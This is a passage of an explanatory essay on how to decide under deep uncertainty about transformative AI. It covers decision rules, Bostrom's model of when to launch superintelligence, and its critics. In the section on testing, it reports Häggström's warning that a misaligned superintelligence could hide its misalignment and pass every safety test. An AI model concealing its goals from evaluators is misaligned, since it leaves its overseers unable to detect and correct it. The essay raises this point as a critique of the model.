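# Decision-making under deep uncertainty about the outcomes of transformative AI

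## Deep uncertainty and the period after transformative AI

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a field of policy analysis that deals with choices people have to make when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how to model the system, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. Analysts have applied its methods to problems such as water supply, flood risk and climate policy, where a plan may have to work for decades. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

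Superintelligence is a narrower idea than transformative AI. It means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s and pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so the first one could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". AI could transform the economy without reaching that level. Software that did most office work about as well as a competent employee would probably be enough. But the hardest questions about the long run concern what happens if superintelligence follows.

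People have to act before they know how transformative AI will turn out. Companies decide when to launch a system, and governments decide whether to let them. Donors choose which research to fund, and households decide how much to save for a retirement that may fall in a very different economy. Waiting for experts to agree is a poor plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that their disagreements are substantive and may last until events settle them.

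### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

Much later work starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot. Knight thought this difference explained why profit exists. An insurer with long records of house fires can price next year's fires and treat them as a regular cost, and competition then erodes any profit from bearing them. When no one can measure the chance, firms cannot plan for it this way, and some end up with gains or losses that competition does not remove.

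One reply to Knight is that a person can always assign odds to unknown outcomes by asking herself which bets she would accept. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) imagined two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Drawing a named colour won $100. Most of the people he asked preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn when red won, and also when black won. No probabilities fit both choices, because the choices imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

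A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe even odds because they have no information is like someone facing the unknown urn. Policy analysts add that the odds may be only part of the problem. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy research institute RAND, lists three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or agree on: the model that links the main forces in a system, the probabilities of its key variables, and how to weigh the outcomes against each other. With AI, people disagree about all three: whether AI progress will speed up further progress, how likely a disaster is, and how much the lives of future generations count against those of people alive now.

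In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss a scale of uncertainty that the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues proposed. At the level just below certainty, which corresponds to Knight's concept of risk, statistics describe the situation adequately. Under "scenario uncertainty", which is deeper, people can list a range of outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to assign a probability to any one of them. Under "recognized ignorance", even the basis for writing scenarios is weak, and at the deepest level people are unaware of what they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an extra level between statistics and scenarios, for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities, such as 5 to 30 percent, but not a single figure.

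On this scale, the next few years of AI are at about the level of scenarios. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes, in its discussion of the period to 2030, that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats AI development as a set of plausible futures that can't be assigned probabilities. The decades after superintelligence probably belong lower down, because there is little basis even for the scenarios.

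The level of uncertainty affects which decision method works. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the usual practice "predict-then-act". Analysts agree on a best estimate of the future and then find the best action for it. This works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, the parties either argue over the projections and do nothing, or settle on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

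### Why the period after superhuman AI is hard to foresee

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, first met the problem when he wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes his recollection of the editor John Campbell rejecting a similar attempt: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

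Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030, would be a point "where our models must be discarded". He based this claim on speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would surpass humans by a comparable margin, and would build their own successors at ever shorter intervals.

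Five years later, Vinge replied to a group of commentators and narrowed the claim. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from physics and mathematics, where it means that a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he accepted "prediction horizon" as part of his meaning. He also distinguished a mild version of the claim, in which progress after superhuman intelligence would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress, from a strong version, in which superhuman minds would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him.

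Even the mild version makes planning difficult, and one reason to accept it, apart from Vinge's intuition, is that there is no past case. An insurer can estimate the odds of a fire from the records of many houses, but no society has built a superintelligence and left a record of what followed, so there is no comparable way to estimate the odds of each outcome. When asked what would happen a month or two after the event, Vinge could offer only analogies, mainly the rise of humankind among the other animals. That happened once, over a very long time, and it gives little idea of what the weaker party could have done about it.

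People also disagree about which model applies. If Good was right, each generation of machines speeds up the design of the next. Vinge sketched the opposite case in his 1998 replies, in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so decades of exponential growth in computing would yield steady, unspectacular gains. He offered this only as the explanation analysts might give in 2050 if no singularity had come. Max More, one of the commentators, took a position between the two, considering human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote.

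Forecasts have since converged somewhat, though mostly on when human-level AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that several independent methods now give earlier dates than before and that the range of estimates has narrowed. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. People who agree on the date can still hold opposite views of the decade after it.

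People's values may also change. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) includes preferences that vary over time among the things decision-makers find hard to anticipate. For most public projects, this means that voters in 2050 may care more about parks than roads. After transformative AI, preferences could change much more fundamentally. Vinge said he could imagine living a thousand or even ten thousand years, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater than himself. Anyone who tries to value such a long life today cannot describe what the being living it would want.

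*Vingean uncertainty* counters that we can know some general things without knowing the details. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, so its programmers, who were weaker players, could not predict its moves. They could still predict that it would steer the game towards a win. The paper compares Deep Blue with a hypothetical program that draws each move at random, using exactly the odds a spectator would give for Deep Blue's next move. The spectator would make the same forecast of the next move for both programs but very different forecasts of the result, because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good move she had overlooked, while a surprising move from the random program is probably a blunder.

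Some inferences do not require knowing the goal. A person who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

This is a good answer to the strong version of Vinge's claim. That version also has an awkward consequence. If people could know nothing about what follows superintelligence, they would have no reason to prefer one preparation for it to another. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for this lack of an adequate basis for saying which of two acts has the better long-run consequences. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the 1998 commentators, complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge did not defend this habit, and replied that speculation about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition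 turned out to be gradual.

The chess example, however, is less helpful for AI than it seems. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was trying to win because they had built it to do so. Developers who are unsure what a superintelligence is trying to achieve can predict that it will probably succeed, but they still know very little about the world it will produce. The argument moves the uncertainty from the machine's actions to its goals without supplying odds.

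### Four rules and one table

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with or without probabilities, and these rules can favor different options given the same facts. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. A government can let developers build superintelligence fast, delay it for some years of safety research, or halt it. The three scenarios are that superintelligence is safe by default, that making it safe is a hard problem but solvable given time, and that the problem is unsolvable. A payoff of 100 stands for the best outcome and −100 for a catastrophe. Delay earns 0 in the unsolvable scenario because the developers pay for research that fails and then give up on building superintelligence. A halt earns 10 in every scenario.

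| Option | Safe by default | Hard but solvable | Unsolvable | Expected utility, equal odds | Expected utility, odds of 90, 5 and 5 percent | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | −100 | −100 | −33 | 80 | −100 | 150 |
| Delay | 80 | 50 | 0 | 43 | 74.5 | 0 | 20 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

**Expected utility** is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With equal odds, delay scores (80 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 43, far higher than building fast. With odds of 90, 5 and 5 percent, building fast scores 90 − 5 − 5 = 80 and delay scores 72 + 2.5 + 0 = 74.5, so building fast is now the better option. If the two bad scenarios split the remaining probability equally, building fast scores higher once the probability of "safe by default" exceeds about 86 percent. Two advisers who put that probability at 80 and 90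 percent would give opposite recommendations, and under deep uncertainty neither could show the other to be wrong.

**Maximin** requires no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the halt. The rule is appealing when the worst outcome is irreversible, but it ignores every other outcome. The halt scores 10 points higher than delay in the unsolvable scenario and 70 and 40 points lower in the other two, yet someone following maximin would choose the halt even if they were almost certain that the safety problem could be solved.

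**Minimax regret** also works without probabilities. It selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a scenario and the best payoff available there. The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 100, 50 and 10, so building fast has regrets of 0, 150 and 110, delay has 20, 0 and 10, and the halt has 90, 40 and 0. The rule selects delay, whose largest regret is only 20. However, adding an option can change the result even if the rule would never select that option. If a fourth option has payoffs of −200 in the first two scenarios and 120 in the unsolvable one, its largest regret is 300, so the rule rejects it. But its presence raises the largest regret of delay to 120 and that of the halt to 110, so the rule now selects the halt.

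**Robust satisficing** sets a floor for what counts as "good enough" and chooses an option that meets it in as many plausible scenarios as possible. With a floor of zero, delay and the halt tie because both pass in every scenario, while building fast fails in two. The result depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 5, only the halt passes in every scenario. With a floor of 20, no option does, and delay ranks first because it passes in two of the three.

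Mogensen and Thorstad raise two doubts about robust satisficing. The first is that counting scenarios looks much like giving each one a probability, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. In the table, an analyst who split "unsolvable" into several scenarios would make the halt look better at a floor of 5 without having learned anything about AI. They think this objection may have an answer. The second is why anyone should settle for a good enough option when she could look for the best one while still taking robustness into account. On this point they compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as he likes and the one with the most approvals wins. If each scenario is treated as a voter who approves every option above the floor, arguments for approval voting may also support robust satisficing. RAND analysts have built a planning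 procedure, Robust Decision Making, around the search for robust options.

All these rules take the payoffs as given, but the payoffs are also open to dispute. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice, which makes human extinction far worse because it prevents every later generation. As a crude illustration, someone with an impersonal view might change the two entries of −100 to −10,000 and leave the rest alone. With probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent, the expected utility of building fast then falls from 80 to −910 and the rule again favors delay, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do.

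The table also shows why P(doom) can mislead. Many people who discuss AI risk sum up their view with this figure, their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone who gives the three scenarios equal odds should put P(doom) at 67 percent if developers build fast and at zero if they delay or halt. A single figure that doesn't specify a policy therefore mixes a judgement about the technology with a guess about how people will behave.

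Anyone proposing how to act before the outcomes of transformative AI are known should therefore be able to say which probabilities the proposal depends on, and what to do if nobody can provide them.

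## When to launch superintelligence: Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for more than twenty years that reducing existential risk should be a leading moral priority. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) addresses the narrower question of which launch date would be best for people alive today. He finds that they should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon. He uses expected utility throughout, so each result depends on assumed probabilities.

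### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small risk of dying on any given day, and the risk adds up. An operation might kill her at once, but if it works she gains many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends on how dangerous the operation is now, whether a better surgeon may become available, and how much she cares about her later years.

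Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but the patient who refuses surgery dies of her illness. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence working on medicine could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view for this analysis, so he counts extinction as the death of everyone now alive and gives no weight to the loss of later generations. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also treats the launch as a single event, although he expects real systems to spread gradually. He uses "risk" to mean the chance that the launch kills everyone.

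### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, the only options are to launch immediately or never. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07 percent. If that risk stayed constant, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

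If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. Launching gives more expected years when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, that threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The general condition uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year of dying, given survival so far, and when it is constant, life expectancy equals one divided by it. Let m0 be the hazard before the launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

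x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case.

Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also reduce accidents and other causes of death that have little to do with ageing. That is fair, assuming superintelligence cures ageing and everyone gets the cure. But the result depends mostly on these two assumptions, as the drop to 33 percent shows.

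### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. He can then derive the best launch date by hand.

Let p be the risk if developers launched today, k the rate at which safety research reduces it, and L the life expectancy after a successful launch. Waiting has a cost, because people die at rate m0 before the launch and each of them loses (1 − p) × L expected years. It also has two benefits. People live through the waiting time itself, which is worth one year per year, and the risk falls by k × p per year, which is worth k × p × L. Waiting pays as long as

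1 + k × p × L > m0 × (1 − p) × L.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − 1/L) ÷ (m0 + k).

With m0 = 1/40 and L = 1,400, the numerator is about 0.0243. If k is 0.1, developers should launch when the risk falls to 0.0243 ÷ 0.125, or about 19 percent, which takes about 9.5 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. If k is 1, the threshold is 2.4 percent and the wait from the same starting risk is about 3 years. If k is 0.02, the threshold is 54 percent, above the starting risk, so they should launch at once. If k is zero, meaning safety research achieves nothing, the formula again gives 97 percent, so the choice between now and never is a special case of this model.

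Appendix A of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* derives the same rule with calculus. Bostrom states progress as a yearly percentage, and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk corresponds to a k of about 0.105. For that rate and a starting risk of 50 percent, his table gives a wait of 9.4 years, which matches the formula. The entry for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year seems to be a misprint, since the table gives 14.3 years but the formula gives about 31.

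Both fast and slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk must fall to a low level before launch, but developers reach that level within a few years. When progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk very little while 2.5 percent of the population dies, so it is better to launch early despite the risk. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when the rate of safety progress, k, is roughly 0.08.

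The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch. If progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, developers who start at a 99 percent risk wait 15.9 years and launch at 19 percent, the same level as those who start at 50 percent.

When k is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50 percent, someone alive today has about a 21 percent chance of dying before the delayed launch and, if she survives that long, a 19 percent chance that the launch kills her. Her expected remaining life is still about 900 years, compared with 700 if developers launch at once and 40 if they never do.

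Bostrom credits an earlier and simpler model to Binder (2021), in which the best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, m. If the risk from launching falls at rate k, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches m ÷ (m + k). The result depends heavily on whether m measures the danger to the species or to an individual. If other threats, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 percent chance per year of wiping out humanity, and k is 0.1, someone who cares only about the survival of the species should launch at a risk of about 1 percent. If m is instead the 2.5 percent yearly chance that an average person dies, the figure is 20 percent.

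### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three factors that affect how people value a very long life. The table shows their effect on one case, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | 11.3 years | 15% |
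| Life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Risk aversion (curvature 0.26) | 8.4 years | 21% |

**Discounting** gives less weight to later years of life. Bostrom discounts only for impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If safety research achieves nothing, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent without discounting to 44 percent.

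Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This is true when safety progress is reasonably fast, but when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

**Quality of life** has the opposite effect, because people who expect a better life after the launch want it sooner. But even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait in the table's case would still be about 3.6 years, because only the chance of reaching it would matter, and a short wait improves that chance. When life after the launch is good enough, discounting also shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it. With an infinitely good life ahead and no discounting, the best wait would be about 9.1 years.

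Bostrom models **risk aversion** as diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further year of life adds less value than the one before. Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom values a life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to x to the power 1 − γ, with the curvature γ set to 0.26. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its value by about 1.67, so a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning to accept the gamble.

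This curvature is fairly mild. When applied to the undiscounted lifespans, it lowers the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent. Bostrom takes it from health economics, where people choose between lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for a life of a thousand years. The assumption matters more in the economist Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction risk, which Bostrom describes as highly sensitive to it.

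### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom splits the time before the launch of superintelligence into two periods. The first lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems in the first period, but during the pause they can test the deployable system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

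He therefore assumes that the pause begins with a burst of safety progress. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, depending on the scenario, and by 2 percent a year after that. At these rates, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by almost half.

The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If a deployable system existed today with a 50 percent risk, and progress slowed to 5 percent a year after the burst, developers should wait 1.3 years. They would then launch at a risk of about 26 percent.

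The lengths of these pauses depend largely on the assumed schedule of progress. Bostrom's table covers eight scenarios and seven starting risks, and 44 of the 56 combinations call for a pause. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly when he assumes progress slows. Under the hand-derived rule, the launch risk, below which launching is better than waiting, is about 2 percent when progress runs at 70 percent a year, 8 percent at 25, and 32 percent at 5. A pause can therefore stop being worthwhile as soon as progress slows. If the burst of progress lasted four years, many of the recommended pauses would be longer.

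Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first period. In many scenarios it is then best to hurry, because time is worth more once the real system exists. If a deployable system would normally arrive in 20 years, the starting risk is 50 percent and ordinary progress is 5 percent a year, the best plan is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. But if the system would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to keep the first period at its normal length and then pause for two or three years.

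Bostrom sums up the plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half is more doubtful than the second, because in the model the only downside of speeding up is losing the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. A real race could also make developers careless or leave nobody with enough of a lead to pause, in which case development would speed up but the planned pause wouldn't happen. Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing, and lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

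The death rate may change before the launch too. Near-superhuman systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause. An effective treatment for ageing would favour a longer one. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but gives no probability for it. This is a significant gap, because the case for an early launch depends on the claim that most people alive today will otherwise die before they can benefit.

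### When nobody knows the starting risk

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker is uncertain and assigns equal probability to seven possible levels of risk when a deployable system first exists: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. In scenarios where such a system is still years away, safety work done in the meantime lowers all seven figures.

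Developers then run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 80 percent fails a test 80 percent of the time, and one with a risk of 10 percent fails 10 percent of the time. After each result, the decision-maker updates the seven probabilities and chooses again whether to launch or wait.

Testing can delay or hasten the launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, where later safety progress is faster, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom's main lesson is that people should choose a policy for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. He adds that such a policy helps only if they are willing to let the results change their decision.

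The model assumes, rather optimistically, that a very dangerous system nearly always fails the tests. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström discusses Bostrom's paper and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his essay *Full speed ahead!*. He warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. It could then pass every test, and the decision-maker in the model would grow more confident with each pass.

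Giving seven risk levels equal probability assumes away most of the deep uncertainty. The levels average exactly 50 percent, and without tests, expected utility depends only on this average. The best launch date is therefore the same as for a system with a known risk of 50 percent. The people in Ellsberg's experiment, who preferred an urn with known odds to one with an unknown mix, would have treated these two cases differently.

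The average also depends on which levels are listed. If the list had stopped at 50 percent, the average would have been 19 percent, and the best plan in the simple model with k at 0.1 would have been to launch at once instead of waiting 9.5 years.

Bostrom does not present the equal probabilities as a real estimate, and he reports the expected delay separately for each true level of risk. His conclusion about responding to evidence does not depend on those probabilities. But the model still assumes that the speed of safety progress is known, and that speed may be the hardest number to estimate.

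Minimax regret is one way to use Bostrom's simple model without assigning probabilities to that speed. The table below applies it to three waiting times, with a starting risk of 50 percent. The entries are expected remaining years of life, calculated from his assumptions.

| Wait | Slow progress (k = 0.02) | Medium (k = 0.1) | Fast (k = 1) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 700 | 700 | 569 |
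| 3 years | 690 | 821 | 1,269 | 78 |
| 9.5 years | 656 | 899 | 1,112 | 157 |

Of these three, the rule selects the three-year wait. Waiting three years loses ten expected years if safety research proves nearly useless, while launching immediately loses 569 if the research proves very productive. So a moderate delay looks sensible even to someone who has no idea how fast safety will improve, as long as they accept the rest of the model.

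*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds the same uncertainty into a model of regulation. The value of a month's pause follows the same condition as in Binder and Bostrom, but the regulator does not know how productive safety research is. She wants to promise a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. Both promises must hold at every level of productivity she cannot rule out.

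Gan works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the most advanced system is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. At the assumed productivity, safety research needs at least 17.2 months of all the developer's computing power to close that gap. Development may take no more than 30 months, so the developer can meet both the cap and the time limit only if the research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. The regulator no longer needs a full set of probabilities, but she does need a lower bound on the research's productivity, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

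### Why the old, the sick and the poor come out for earlier dates

The best launch date is earlier for people with fewer years left to live, because they have less time to wait for the risk to fall. We can see this in the hand-derived rule by changing m0 while keeping k at 0.1 and the starting risk at 50 percent. Someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch within about a month, at a risk of almost 50 percent. Someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait about 13 years, until the risk is down to 14 percent.

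Illness, like old age, favors an earlier launch. So do poverty and misery, because people whose lives are going badly lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This view, called prioritarianism, gives extra weight to the interests of the old, sick and poor, which moves the best launch date for society as a whole earlier.

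How the best launch date moves depends on who counts as worse off. Counting the people with the fewest years left as worse off gives the old extra weight and moves the date earlier, while counting those who have lived the fewest years so far gives the young extra weight and may move it later. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will each die at 30 without a drug, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim to it. He prefers to use total lifespan, which in rich countries again favours an earlier date.

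Bostrom's result would change most under the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. Success would then be worth less and the young would have the most to lose, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would not trade more than a month.

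The weak point of the distributional argument is its assumption that the poor would receive the same treatments as everyone else. For someone who would not get them, life expectancy after the launch stays at about 40 years, so the acceptable risk under the go/no-go condition is zero. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the paper. He also warns that what people say they want may differ from what is good for them under his model, so how these groups actually view the risk is a separate question.

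### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the paper ignores future generations. Häggström finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the idea that the far future matters. In 2003, Bostrom argued that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays could be worth it if they made extinction less likely.

In reply to readers, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately. He also argued that real governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live.

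People may care less about future generations than about those alive today, but even a little concern for them changes the best launch date a great deal. When k is 0.1 and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best date for people alive today is 9.5 years away, at a risk of 19 percent. If they waited 20 years, the risk would fall to about 7 percent and they would lose about a tenth of their expected years. Anyone willing to give up that tenth for the sake of all later generations should wait about twice as long as Bostrom's rule suggests.

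A second dispute concerns the 97 percent figure. Bostrom has said that calling a risk that high acceptable would be misleading. The simple model shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97 percent. It leaves out distribution and risk aversion, which he addresses later.

To press the point, critics cite a footnote in which Bostrom lets P(doom) stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies scores the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the certain plan monstrous, but it is the better of the two for anyone who cares about humanity's future, because some people are certain to survive.

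Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to judge a plan to kill people differently from a decision to let technology continue, even if the expected numbers are the same. He added that the plan would produce a very unequal outcome. These distinctions are reasonable, but they apply less to a deliberate launch, because someone who knowingly starts a system with a high chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology continue.

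People also want things that life-years do not capture. They may want their children to grow up, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but he thinks its effects on timing roughly cancel out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument covers only love between people who are alive now. It leaves out a person's wish for humanity to continue after her death, even though that is also a wish of someone alive today.

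Häggström suspects, though he offers no survey evidence, that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, the mild curvature in Bostrom's model can't describe that person's preferences. Someone who turns down 1,400 years at a 1 percent risk must either value them barely 1 percent more than the 40 years she expects now, or care about something other than her own lifespan. The second explanation seems more likely.

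Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon operates after the patient agrees, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone. Häggström does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. This seems to be the most serious problem with the surgery comparison, because although the model may show what is good for a patient, that does not give anyone else the right to decide for her.

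Häggström also calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the conclusions when someone attacks them. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and a note above the online version advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reads like advice, and Häggström worries that people in power will take it that way.

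The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a problem for the quality weights, q0 and q1. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises Paul's 2014 argument that a person cannot know what some experiences are like until she has them, and that some also change what she values. She therefore cannot fully judge beforehand whether to choose such an experience, because her preferences may be different afterwards. Ji, who writes about AI systems that advise people on major decisions, warns that a probability or a score can make such a future look more settled than it is. A life of 1,400 years among superintelligent machines would probably be impossible to imagine accurately in advance and would probably change what a person values, so giving it a quality weight of 2 has the same effect.

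Uncertainty about how good life would be after the launch matters less if it would be many times better than life now, because its exact quality then makes little difference to the best launch date. With a 3 percent discount rate, a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 4.1 years if that life is ten times as good and 3.6 years if it is a thousand times as good. Quality matters more for smaller improvements, since the wait is 6.7 years if life is only twice as good. Without discounting, a successful launch would still beat 40 ordinary years if each of the 1,400 years after it were only a tenth as good as a year now. But Bostrom assumes that the quality weights for life before and after the launch are both positive. If a launch could also leave people alive in conditions worse than death, the model would need a probability and a value for that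 outcome, and Paul's argument suggests that nobody can work out the value in advance.

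## How much extinction risk to accept for growth, and what to spend on reducing it

Bostrom's threshold comes from counting years of life. Economists more often start from consumption, the goods and services people use in a year, and ask how much risk a higher standard of living is worth.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who controls an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. In each year that the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction. The planner chooses only T, the number of years to run it. After T years, consumption has risen from c0 to c0 × e^(g×T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ×T). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the new amount forever.

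One more year of AI brings growth of g and a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in multiples of a year's consumption. A typical American estimate puts a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. The planner should keep the AI running while δ × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g ÷ δ.

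She eventually stops, because v rises as people get richer. An extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life is worth more. How fast v rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Curvature here applies to consumption within a year, whereas Bostrom applied it to the length of a life.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the long-run American growth rate. He admits his values for δ are made up. If δ is 1 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 10.

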